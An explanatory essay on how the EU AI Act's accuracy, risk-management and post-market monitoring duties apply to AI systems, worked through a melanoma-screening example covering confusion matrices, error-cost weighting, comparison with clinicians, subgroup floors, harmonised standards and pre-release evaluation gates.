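# Release gates and post-deployment monitoring as evidence that an AI system is accurate enough

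## What does a legal accuracy requirement demand?

A legal accuracy requirement obliges the maker or user of a product to ensure that its results are right often enough for the product's purpose. The most prominent example for AI is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category for AI whose errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The category can include software that helps doctors diagnose disease and software that ranks job applicants. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not specify a figure.

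A company can respond to an accuracy requirement by testing each version of its system before release and blocking any that falls short under a rule fixed in advance. Engineers call this an evaluation gate. The company can also keep measuring accuracy while the system handles real cases. The Act has provisions on both, spread across several articles.

### A tool that sorts skin lesions

Imagine a company whose software sorts photographs of skin lesions. A clinic uploads a photograph, the software computes a score for it, and any score above a fixed value, the decision cut-off, flags the lesion for a dermatologist. Clinics send in 1,000 lesions a week, of which 2% are melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. An average week looks like this:

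| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 18.4 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214.4 | 785.6 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this kind of table a confusion matrix. Fractional counts such as 18.4 are long-run averages. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 18.4 of 20 melanomas, or 92%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 784 of 980 harmless lesions, or 80%. The tool misses 1.6 melanomas a week. It also raises 196 false alarms a week, so only about one in twelve flagged patients has melanoma.

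The company declares in its instructions for use that the tool has a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. Both claims are true on the day of release. Sensitivity is 92%, two percentage points above the declared minimum, which comes to 0.4 melanomas a week. Specificity is 80%, exactly the declared minimum. These are the true rates, which the tool would show over an unlimited number of cases. The company has only estimates from the cases it has tested, so it can't be certain that both claims are true.

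Most people would expect "accuracy" to mean something simpler, the share of all answers that are right. This plain accuracy is a weighted average of the other two rates:

plain accuracy = (share of melanomas × sensitivity) + (share of harmless lesions × specificity)

The skin tool's overall accuracy is 0.02 × 92% + 0.98 × 80%, or 80.24%. A program that never flags anything would miss all 20 melanomas but be right about the 980 harmless lesions, so its accuracy would be 98%, almost 18 points higher than the tool's.

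This result arises because only 2% of lesions are melanomas, so specificity carries 98% of the weight in plain accuracy and sensitivity only 2%. If the tool's sensitivity halved, from 92% to 46%, it would miss nine more melanomas every week, but plain accuracy would fall only from 80.24% to 79.32%. Davenport's lecture slides, *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, give a similar example for a cancer that occurs in 1% of cases. A test that always answers "no cancer" has a lower error rate (1%) than one that finds every cancer but raises a false alarm in 2% of healthy cases (1.98%).

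### What "accuracy" means in the Act

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, warned in early 2022, while the Act was still a draft, that a law built on plain accuracy would reward the wrong systems. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) gives the example of a cancer test that has high "accuracy" but could still have a false negative rate high enough that patients die.

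The European Commission, the EU's executive, kept the word "accuracy" but explained it in its instructions to CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the technical standards for the Act. The instructions matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the version now in force, defines accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which its makers designed it. It treats "statistical accuracy" as one possible metric among several. Shrishak thought the same wording in the first request, of May 2023, was a step in the right direction, though the term still seemed misleading.

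A standardisation request binds the people who write standards, not courts, but the Act's own definitions support the same reading. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, reproduces the Act's definition of performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use.

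That gives the provider considerable influence over the standard it has to meet. If the provider sells the skin tool for deciding which patients a dermatologist should see first, someone will still look at the unflagged lesions later. If it sells the tool for deciding which patients to send home, a missed melanoma may stay missed. A sensitivity of 92% could be appropriate for the first purpose and far too low for the second, even though the software and its confusion matrix are the same.

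The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also has an accuracy principle. It requires the personal data an organisation holds to be correct and, where necessary, up to date, but it does not address how well a system does its job.

### From the duty to a gate

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* covers accuracy in three short paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design and build high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics.

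So the Act fixes neither the metric nor the level. Under *Recital 74*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission explains that state of the art means established good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. The skin tool's maker must therefore keep up with what competent makers of such tools achieve, but need not match a recent laboratory record.

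Standards may never set an accuracy threshold for every product, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Centre expects standards mainly to govern how providers choose and justify their own metrics and thresholds.

Once the developer has chosen, it must test the system. Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, which covers risk management, requires testing before the system goes on the market, whatever other tests the developer runs along the way. The testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. The natural reading is a minimum rate, such as a sensitivity of 90%. A stricter reading would also require a stated degree of confidence that the true rate reaches the minimum, since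 a poor system can score well by chance on a limited number of cases. On either reading, it is an acceptance threshold, the lowest measured performance at which the developer may release the system. It is separate from the decision cut-off, which applies to a single photograph.

The most important word is "prior", because it stops a company from choosing its metric after seeing the results. Suppose a new version of the skin tool has 88% sensitivity and 84% specificity. It finds fewer melanomas than the old version but also raises fewer false alarms. A company that had committed to 90% sensitivity would have to hold the new version back. If it could choose its metric afterwards, it could report that plain accuracy had risen from 80.2% to 84.1% and announce an improvement.

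Article 9(8) requires thresholds fixed in advance but does not itself bar the release of a system that misses them. That bar comes from two other requirements. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, and the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the formal demonstration of compliance, before placing the system on the market. Together, the three requirements create an evaluation gate, although the Act never uses that term.

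### What the clinic learns

The provider must then give the test result to the deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses the system under their own authority, which here is the clinic. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* says the instructions for use must include the level of accuracy, with its metrics, against which the provider has tested and validated the system "and which can be expected". The instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that level and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

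A clinic that bought the skin tool should therefore find more in the instructions than "sensitivity at least 90%, specificity at least 80%". If the company knows or could foresee that the tool does worse on dark skin or on photographs from older phones, the instructions should include that too. A tool with an overall sensitivity of 92% can have a much lower sensitivity in a small group. For example, if one melanoma in ten occurs in a group where the tool finds only 65% of them, and it finds 95% in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still 92%.

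Article 13 also combines a test result with a forecast. The tested level describes how the tool performed on photographs the company had collected by a certain date, while the expected level concerns patients not yet photographed. A gate supplies the tested figure directly, but it supports the forecast only to the extent that the new patients and their photographs resemble the old ones, so the Act's requirements continue after the sale.

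### The duty after release

The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires the provider to set up a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects, documents and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. Waiting for complaints would not meet this standard. The data must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. According to *Recital 155*, the purpose is for providers to learn from experience in use and be able to take corrective action in good time.

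Article 72 leaves open how much the provider must measure. It sets no frequency, sample size or minimum share of cases for which someone must establish the right answer. However, a weekly count of flagged lesions would not satisfy its requirement for "relevant data". The data must show whether the system continues to meet requirements that include Article 15, and a count of flags cannot show whether the tool still finds nine melanomas in ten. The count could stay at 214 a week while sensitivity fell sharply, if the tool flagged a few more harmless lesions in place of the cancers it missed.

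The better reading of Articles 15 and 72 is that a fall in accuracy after release does not automatically prove a breach, but a provider that has no means of noticing the fall is already in breach of its monitoring duty. Article 15 requires developers to design and develop systems so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider that did this properly could argue that it has done its part, even if a clinic later buys a worse camera and sensitivity drops. The argument has some merit, because no developer controls everything that happens in a clinic. But Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and Article 72 would have little point if release settled the question of compliance for good.

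The clinic also has duties as the system's deployer. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system's operation based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products). To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also keep any automatic logs they hold for at least six months.

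Relying heavily on this to catch a decline would be unwise. Suppose the skin tool's sensitivity fell from 92% to 85%, well below the declared level. All the clinics together would miss 1.4 more melanomas a week. A single clinic would see a fraction of that, and might not learn of a missed melanoma until the patient came back months later. Only someone who pools the clinics' cases, normally the provider, has much chance of noticing the change. But the provider depends on the clinics for the data. Article 72 refers to data which "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither gives the provider a clear right to each patient's eventual diagnosis, so a sensible provider will write that right into its contracts.

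Articles 9 and 15 thus lead up to a gate, Articles 72 and 26 describe continuous evaluation, and the declared figures of Article 13 link the two. Article 9 also defines risk management as a continuous process over the whole lifecycle, and Article 9(2) requires the provider to feed the monitoring data back into it. If the skin tool's maker learned from clinics that the tool missed melanomas under fingernails, it would have to evaluate that risk. It could then sensibly add such cases to the test that the next version must pass.

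### When the duties begin

Most of this is not yet binding, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification or screening job applicants, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include medical-device law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The skin tool therefore falls under the 2028 date if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for diagnostic software.

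Late standards were a main reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The rest, including the one on accuracy, were still in preparation.

Medical-device law might also take over part of the accuracy requirement and its testing rule for the skin tool. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Annex I products because the product's own safety law already protects people equally well. The Commission's power to limit duties does not cover Articles 26 and 72.

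On a literal reading of the Act, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 13, 15 and 26, whereas Article 72 is in Chapter IX.

Article 72 is formally in application but will probably have no real effect until December 2027 at the earliest. It covers high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is postponed except for one paragraph on guidelines. Article 72 also requires providers to check continuous compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by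 2 August 2030 in any case.

The timetable for guidance fits that reading. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's amending regulation replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Medical-device law already requires the skin tool's maker to run a surveillance system. Article 72(4) will let the company build the AI Act's monitoring into that system, as long as the level of protection is equivalent.

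## How accurate is accurate enough?

The delay gives the skin tool's maker more time to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate", which the Act leaves to the company. Turning that word into a declared sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% takes some statistics, but mostly decisions about which errors matter more and how many of them patients should have to bear.

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) break the task of deciding whether a model is accurate enough into four choices. A provider selects metrics, balances them against each other, measures them on test data and sets an acceptance threshold. The researchers illustrate these choices with a melanoma detector and call them "techno-normative" because each combines a technical step with a judgement about acceptable harm.

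### The four choices

Before picking a metric, the provider has to decide which aspects of performance count as accuracy, since the Commission understands the word as the capability to do the job. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) proposes choosing the aspects that are relevant to the system's risks. Response time would count in a connected car, where a correct answer that arrives late can cause a crash, but not in a skin tool, where an extra ten seconds harms nobody.

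Every metric implies a weight for each kind of error. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Precision, the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas (8.6% for the skin tool), leaves out missed melanomas. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With 20 melanomas and 980 harmless lesions a week, one miss lowers it as much as 49 false alarms do. The company may not have chosen that weighting deliberately, since 49 is just the ratio of harmless lesions to melanomas. In a clinic where 5% of lesions were melanomas, it would be 19.

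Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to justify its metrics. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric for a given use or specify what form the justification should take.

A provider with several metrics must also decide whether to combine them. The F-score combines precision and sensitivity into one figure, and raising its parameter β gives more weight to sensitivity. Because the weight does not rise in proportion to β, even a provider that knows its priorities will struggle to choose a value that reflects them, and an auditor will struggle to infer the priorities from the value. A weighted sum is easier to interpret. Separate figures are even clearer, but the provider must still decide how much each metric matters when it sets the minimums, such as 90% for one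 and 80% for the other.

Measuring accuracy requires judgments that can affect the result. The provider needs test photographs that resemble those of future patients, and it usually gets them by stratified sampling, which means choosing certain characteristics and keeping them in fixed proportions. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands already make 48 groups, so a test set with 480 melanomas would contain ten per group on average. Many developers therefore match each characteristic separately, without controlling the combinations. The test set can then have the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned patients, but hardly any dark-skinned women. Developers also have to decide how to represent different camera types, and whether photographs of the same patient may appear in both the training and test data.

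The value judgement is easiest to see in the acceptance threshold, because the threshold sets how much harm the provider will tolerate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list the decisions the provider must make. If the provider compares the system with people, it must choose between the average practitioner and the best one. If it uses two metrics, it must decide whether the system has to do better on both. Sampling error leaves a range around every measured figure, so the provider must also decide how much of that range has to lie above the threshold.

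### From error costs to a decision cut-off

The relative weight of the two errors also determines where the decision cut-off should lie. Suppose the tool's score for a lesion is a true probability, *p*, that it is melanoma. Let *M* be the harm of a missed melanoma and *F* the harm of a false alarm, with correct answers doing no harm:

expected harm of leaving the lesion unflagged = *p* × *M*

expected harm of flagging it = (1 − *p*) × *F*

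Flagging is the better choice when the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

flag when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed melanoma and a false alarm were equally bad, the tool should flag only lesions that are more likely than not to be melanoma. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 19 false alarms, the probability cut-off for flagging a lesion drops to 1/20, or 5%. If it is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cut-off drops to about 1%.

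The rule depends on calibration, which means that about 5% of lesions with a score of 5% must be melanomas. Many systems produce scores that only rank cases, and their makers have to convert the scores into probabilities first. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. That is reasonable while dermatologists have free appointments, but less so once false alarms take up the available appointments and a patient with melanoma has to wait.

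A more basic objection is to the weighing itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor, much as the formula does, and note that using any such factor means measuring a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale, which some ethicists reject. The objection is serious, but the provider still has to choose a cut-off. Even if it chooses on other grounds, such as the number of appointments available, anyone can calculate the weight at which that cut-off would be right. For a calibrated tool with a cut-off of 5%, the weight is 19.

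An auditor can check whether the cut-off matches the company's argument for release. If the company argues that a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 false alarms but has set the cut-off at 5%, either the argument or the cut-off is wrong. This check is useful because the company itself suffers little from either kind of error. Misses harm patients with melanoma, and false alarms burden healthy patients and busy clinics.

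### The tool against the clinicians

Now suppose that clinicians assessing the same 1,000 lesions have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. They miss 3 of the 20 melanomas and raise 98 false alarms, while the tool misses 1.6 melanomas and raises 196 false alarms. The tool therefore misses 1.4 fewer melanomas but raises 98 more false alarms. It does less total harm than the clinicians only if one missed melanoma does more harm than 70 false alarms (98 / 1.4 = 70).

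| One missed melanoma counts as | Total harm, tool | Total harm, clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 197.6 | 101 |
| 20 false alarms | 228 | 158 |
| 70 false alarms | 308 | 308 |
| 200 false alarms | 516 | 698 |

The table gives harm in units of one false alarm. More testing of the tool could not show which row is right. Evidence about patient outcomes helps, such as how much a six-month delay shortens the life of someone with melanoma, or how many false alarms lead to unnecessary surgery, but someone still has to compare the harm of a delay with the harm of a false alarm.

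The standard metrics give an answer without anyone having to choose the weight. The clinicians win easily on plain accuracy, by 89.9% to 80.2%. They win narrowly on balanced accuracy, by 87.5% to 86%, as expected, because its implied weight of 49 is below the break-even weight of 70. An F-score with β set to 2, a common choice when sensitivity matters more, gives the clinicians 44% and the tool 31%. The tool would pull ahead only with β above 7.4. The tool leads by seven points on sensitivity, so a company that wanted it to look good would report sensitivity alone.

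The break-even weight also depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions examined. It equals the number of harmless lesions per melanoma, multiplied by the extra false-alarm rate and divided by the gain in sensitivity, which here is 49 × 0.10 / 0.07, or 70. In a clinic for high-risk patients, where 5% of lesions were melanomas, the same sensitivities and false-alarm rates would give 27. At 1%, they would give 141. A declared level of accuracy can therefore be appropriate in one clinic but not in another, even if the tool performs identically in both.

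The break-even weight also depends on which sensitivity figure the clinic uses for the tool. The tool's true sensitivity is 92%, but the company promises only 90%. At 90%, the tool would miss two melanomas a week, one fewer than the clinicians, and the break-even weight would rise from 70 to 98. A clinic that relies on the company's declaration when buying the tool should use 98.

The company should try a higher cut-off before anyone concludes that the tool is worse than the clinicians at a weight of 50. Raising the cut-off would reduce both false alarms and sensitivity. If the tool could then match the clinicians' 85% and 90%, it would be as good as they are, and the company would merely have released a version set to avoid more misses. If it could not, the clinicians would be better at telling melanomas from moles.

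### Average human performance as a floor

Companies could more easily decide whether a system is accurate enough if the law specified what to compare it with. Schnurr proposes that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task. If a conventional technical system already does the task better than people, that system's accuracy would become the minimum. Other AI systems would be included in the comparison once their level of accuracy had been established for a reasonable time and was no longer exceptional.

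Schnurr reads the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Recital 74 as the commonly available alternatives, and argues that an AI system should at least match their accuracy because it tends to bring risks, such as opacity, that a human or a simpler machine does not. Schnurr considers but does not adopt a stricter requirement that the improvement in accuracy be large enough to compensate for the added risks, because such different risks and benefits do not simply offset one another and because the recital makes the state of the art itself the benchmark.

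The proposal has advantages for companies and regulators. It replaces an adjective with something measurable. A much better new product would not immediately make every older one unlawful, so competitors would have time to catch up and clinics would not have to write off what they had bought. A provider could still release a system below the floor if it proved that the system's other benefits outweighed the risks, as might be the case for a skin tool in a region without dermatologists. A provider that met the floor would have a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, however, that presumption comes from harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, so the principle would first have to be included in one of these.

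Several CERRE members, including Amazon, Microsoft and two national telecoms regulators, gave the project support or input, but the views are Schnurr's own.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude instead that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work", given the variety of high-risk uses and the value judgements in every evaluation. Their best evidence is the case of a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner notices something suspicious. A tool that replaced the yearly checks would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that supplemented visits to the general practitioner could be less accurate and still be appropriate. A single threshold would be too lenient for the first use or needlessly strict for the second.

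Schnurr agrees that precise thresholds can rarely be set for all high-risk systems at once, and wants separate standards for individual fields. These standards can be numerical, since EU law already sets numerical minimums for some medical tests. The remaining disagreement is over whether every field can use the same comparator, the average performer of the same task.

### Three uses of one tool

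The floor fits best when the tool replaces a specialist, because the obvious comparator is the dermatologist the patient would otherwise have seen. But in the figures above, the tool has higher sensitivity than the clinicians and lower specificity, so whether it reaches "average human accuracy" depends on the metric or on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If a miss counts as more than 70 false alarms, the tool does less total harm than the clinicians, yet a rule requiring it to match them on both measures would still exclude it. A rule based only on sensitivity would admit a program that flags every lesion.

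The average also hides differences between clinics. If one hospital's dermatologists find 95% of melanomas, replacing them with a tool that finds 92% would miss more melanomas, even though the tool meets a minimum of 85%. There is a good case for requiring a tool that replaces clinicians to exceed the average. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention arguments for this, including the difficulty of contesting an automated decision and the risk of bias.

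Suppose instead that a dermatologist will examine all 1,000 patients and the tool only decides who goes first. If the clinic used to see patients in order of arrival, the first 214 would have included about 4 of the 20 melanomas. The 214 patients the tool flags include 18.4. That is a large improvement, even if a specialist looking at each photograph would have sorted the patients better.

So the result of Schnurr's test depends on how one describes the task. The tool may fail if the task is diagnosis, but it easily passes if the task is ordering a queue. A tool with a sensitivity of 50% would also pass, so the floor is too low here to be of much use. The harm of a miss is now the extra wait for the 1.6 patients the tool sends to the back. That may be tolerable if the whole queue clears in two weeks. If it takes six months, those patients could be much worse off than under the old system,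 and the company would need a far better reason for its threshold than how well a first-come, first-served queue performs.

Some AI systems do things no human did before, so there is no average human performance to match. For example, a pharmacy chain might photograph every mole its customers have, including those they would never have shown to a doctor. Schnurr suggests that such a system be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users or a subgroup of them, assessed case by case. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every fallible tool, because some customers will assume an unflagged mole is harmless.

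Comparing the tool with doing nothing is more workable. If 2% of the moles were melanomas, as in the clinics, the tool would find 18.4 melanomas per 1,000 moles that would otherwise go unnoticed and raise 196 false alarms. It would do more good than harm if missing a melanoma were worse than about 11 false alarms. But melanoma would be much rarer among moles that worry nobody. At 0.2%, the tool would find 1.84 melanomas per 1,000 moles and raise about 200 false alarms, so missing a melanoma would have to be worse than about 108 false alarms. False reassurance would raise that threshold further.

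The average performer is therefore a sensible default standard where a system takes over an existing job, mainly because a company that falls short has to explain why. Someone still has to choose the metrics and weights. The opposite view, that the required accuracy depends on context, is a more accurate description but gives an authority little to enforce. A regulator could get most of the benefit of both views by requiring every provider to state what its system replaces, how well that performs on each metric, and the weight at which the system performs better overall.

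### Minimums for subgroups

A system can meet a threshold for all patients together and still perform badly for some of them. In the earlier example, sensitivity was 92% overall but only 65% in a group with a tenth of the melanomas. That group accounts for 0.7 of the 1.6 melanomas missed each week, or 44%.

Annex IV requires the provider to document the accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it intends the system to be used. This duty to report is weaker than a duty to reach a minimum, and the Act does not say that every group must meet the same threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it. Schnurr supports breaking results down by group where this helps identify risks, but warns that imposing a particular fairness measure can introduce other biases.

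The case for holding every group to the same minimum is that an average can overstate how well the system works for a small group. A patient in that group who reads "sensitivity at least 90%" has been misled. The company could often have improved the group's sensitivity by collecting more photographs from it, or by lowering the decision cut-off for its members and accepting more false alarms among them.

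But a common floor can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If clinicians find only 55% of melanomas in the group, blocking a tool that finds 65% would leave patients with worse detection. The company might also meet the floor by excluding the group from the tool's intended purpose, which would leave those patients without the tool. Setting each group's floor at the level of its present care avoids these problems but accepts existing inequality. It is still the better rule as a bare minimum, provided that the instructions prominently state the tool's lower accuracy for the group and the company has a plan to raise it.

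### The temptation to declare a low level

Because the provider writes its own declaration, it has a reason to declare a lower accuracy than its system achieves. Suppose the company declared a sensitivity of at least 80% instead of 90%. If it also used the declared level as its acceptance threshold, the next version would be less likely to fail its release test. After release, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 80% without making the declaration false, although the tool would then miss 4 melanomas a week instead of 1.6.

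Competition discourages this when buyers compare figures, but it may also push companies to exaggerate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Clinics can compare declarations only if the companies use the same metrics on similar patients, which the Act does not require. A hospital that has built its routines around one product may not compare products at all.

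Article 13 requires the company to state the level of accuracy "which can be expected", so a company that expects 92% does not meet the requirement by writing 80%. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the state of the art, so declaring a very low figure could itself be evidence of non-compliance. Schnurr's floor would further limit how low a figure the company could declare. The company could remove most of the doubt by declaring both the sensitivity it measured, with its margin of error, and the minimum below which it will act. The clinic could then see the gap between them.

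### What the standards settle

In its first request to the standards bodies, in 2023, the Commission asked for tools and metrics to measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" specific to certain systems. CEN and CENELEC planned to respond with prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers the drafting committee's work, reported in February that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission, before the public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote.

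Accuracy has since moved to its own part. In July 2026, a list on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gave Part 2 as transparency and had no part on accuracy. According to a project page of the German standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on Part 4, "Accuracy", formally began on 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. The Part 4 page listed no draft in August. An older DIN entry still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" and gives a draft date of January 2027, but its abstract describes transparency, so the date probably doesn't apply to accuracy.

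The committee keeps its drafts confidential, so the public sees only summaries of their scope. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for prEN 18229-4, describes a standard that will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in any sector. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the combined draft was meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Like the Joint Research Centre, they expect the standard to let providers set the acceptable level of accuracy, with enforcement authorities making the final decision. European standards usually avoid difficult questions of value, and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates for the many fields the standard would cover.

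ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers the testing of systems that sort cases into classes, as the skin tool does. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), draws on it in a non-binding guide to the accuracy requirement. Developers who compare two models should prepare the data identically, use the same test set for both and keep training cases out of it. They should also compare the system with a trivial baseline, such as a program that always gives the most common answer, but never with that alone. For the skin tool, that baseline would score 98% on plain accuracy, so the company could at least see that it had picked a poor metric. Portail Qualité lists a successor in preparation, ISO/IEC 4213, which extends to other tasks such as regression (predicting a quantity) and recommendation. Rules of this kind make a comparison fair, but the company still has to decide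 how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one melanoma.

AESIA advises providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and risks. Its invented example is a system that separates true complaints from false ones, where the risk is that someone whose true complaint is classified as false does not get proper treatment. One of the provider's chosen metrics is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen true complaint as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. But this metric covers all possible cut-offs, and only the one in use affects the people who complain. To show how many true complaints the system would reject, the provider would also have to report the error rate at that cut-off.

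## How does an evaluation gate decide whether a system is released?

Once the skin tool's maker has chosen its metrics and minimums, it freezes a version of the software, fixes the test set and the rule for passing, scores the version, applies the rule and records the verdict. A version that passes then goes to clinics in stages, because a test on stored photographs can't show everything that happens in a clinic.

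### Freezing the candidate

Engineers call the version under test the candidate, and it includes everything that can change an answer. For the skin tool, that is the trained model, the code that crops each photograph and the decision cut-off. If the company tests the tool with a cut-off of 5% and an engineer later raises it to 8% to reduce false alarms for the dermatologists, the test result no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

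Systems built on language models have more parts to freeze, because their answers also depend on the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request, and on any documents the system searches. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software engineering for AI, treats the whole configuration as the unit to roll back, because an old model may depend on old versions of the data around it.

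In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew a prompt instruction that told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep its answers short. Anthropic had released the instruction four days earlier, after weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations it ran, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The original test set had been too narrow to detect it.

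### Fixing the test and the rule

The skin tool's test set consists of photographs with known diagnoses, and the developers used none of these photographs for training. The people who hold the test set should not be the ones building the model. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early automated gate that separates the two jobs. One team supplies the test set and the conditions for passing, and another submits models. This makes it harder to tailor a model to the test, but each pass or fail result still reveals a little about the test set, so the system requires a new one after a fixed number of attempts.

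The team writes the rule in a file before the run, and the software applies it to every new version. In the system that Renggli and colleagues built, a condition can use the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of cases on which the two disagree. For example, a team could require the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate, or to change fewer than 10% of the old model's answers. The team can check the limit on changed answers without knowing the correct diagnoses. This limit could matter to a clinic because two versions with the same sensitivity can miss different melanomas, and a doctor who has learned where the old version tends to fail would have to learn this again for the new one.

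Teams should not remove a case from the test set just because the system fails it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out a method for testing companies' AI agents, lets teams retire obsolete cases after a review, but forbids retiring a case to make a version pass.

### Four kinds of condition

The simplest condition is an absolute floor, such as a sensitivity of 90%, but it catches a decline only once performance falls below the floor. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing chatbot that had not yet launched. The chatbot had to complete at least 80% of its test tasks. Earlier versions completed 92–95%, so a new version could have dropped 12 percentage points and still met this condition. Over four weeks, 36 of 38 test runs passed. The other two failed a separate condition, which required 80% of the answers that needed a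 source to cite one, because only half did.

A limit on loss restricts how much worse the candidate can perform than the version in use on the same cases. Without this limit, the skin tool's maker could replace a version that has 92% sensitivity with one that has 90%. The new version would still meet the floor, but clinics would miss more melanomas. The company decides in advance the largest loss it will accept, which is called the non-inferiority margin. The company still needs the floor, because small losses add up. With a margin of one point, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 87% over five releases, with each release passing the test.

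Either condition can also apply to each subgroup separately. In an example from the documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the area under the ROC curve must be at least 0.7 and no lower than the old model's, both for all cases together and for each age.

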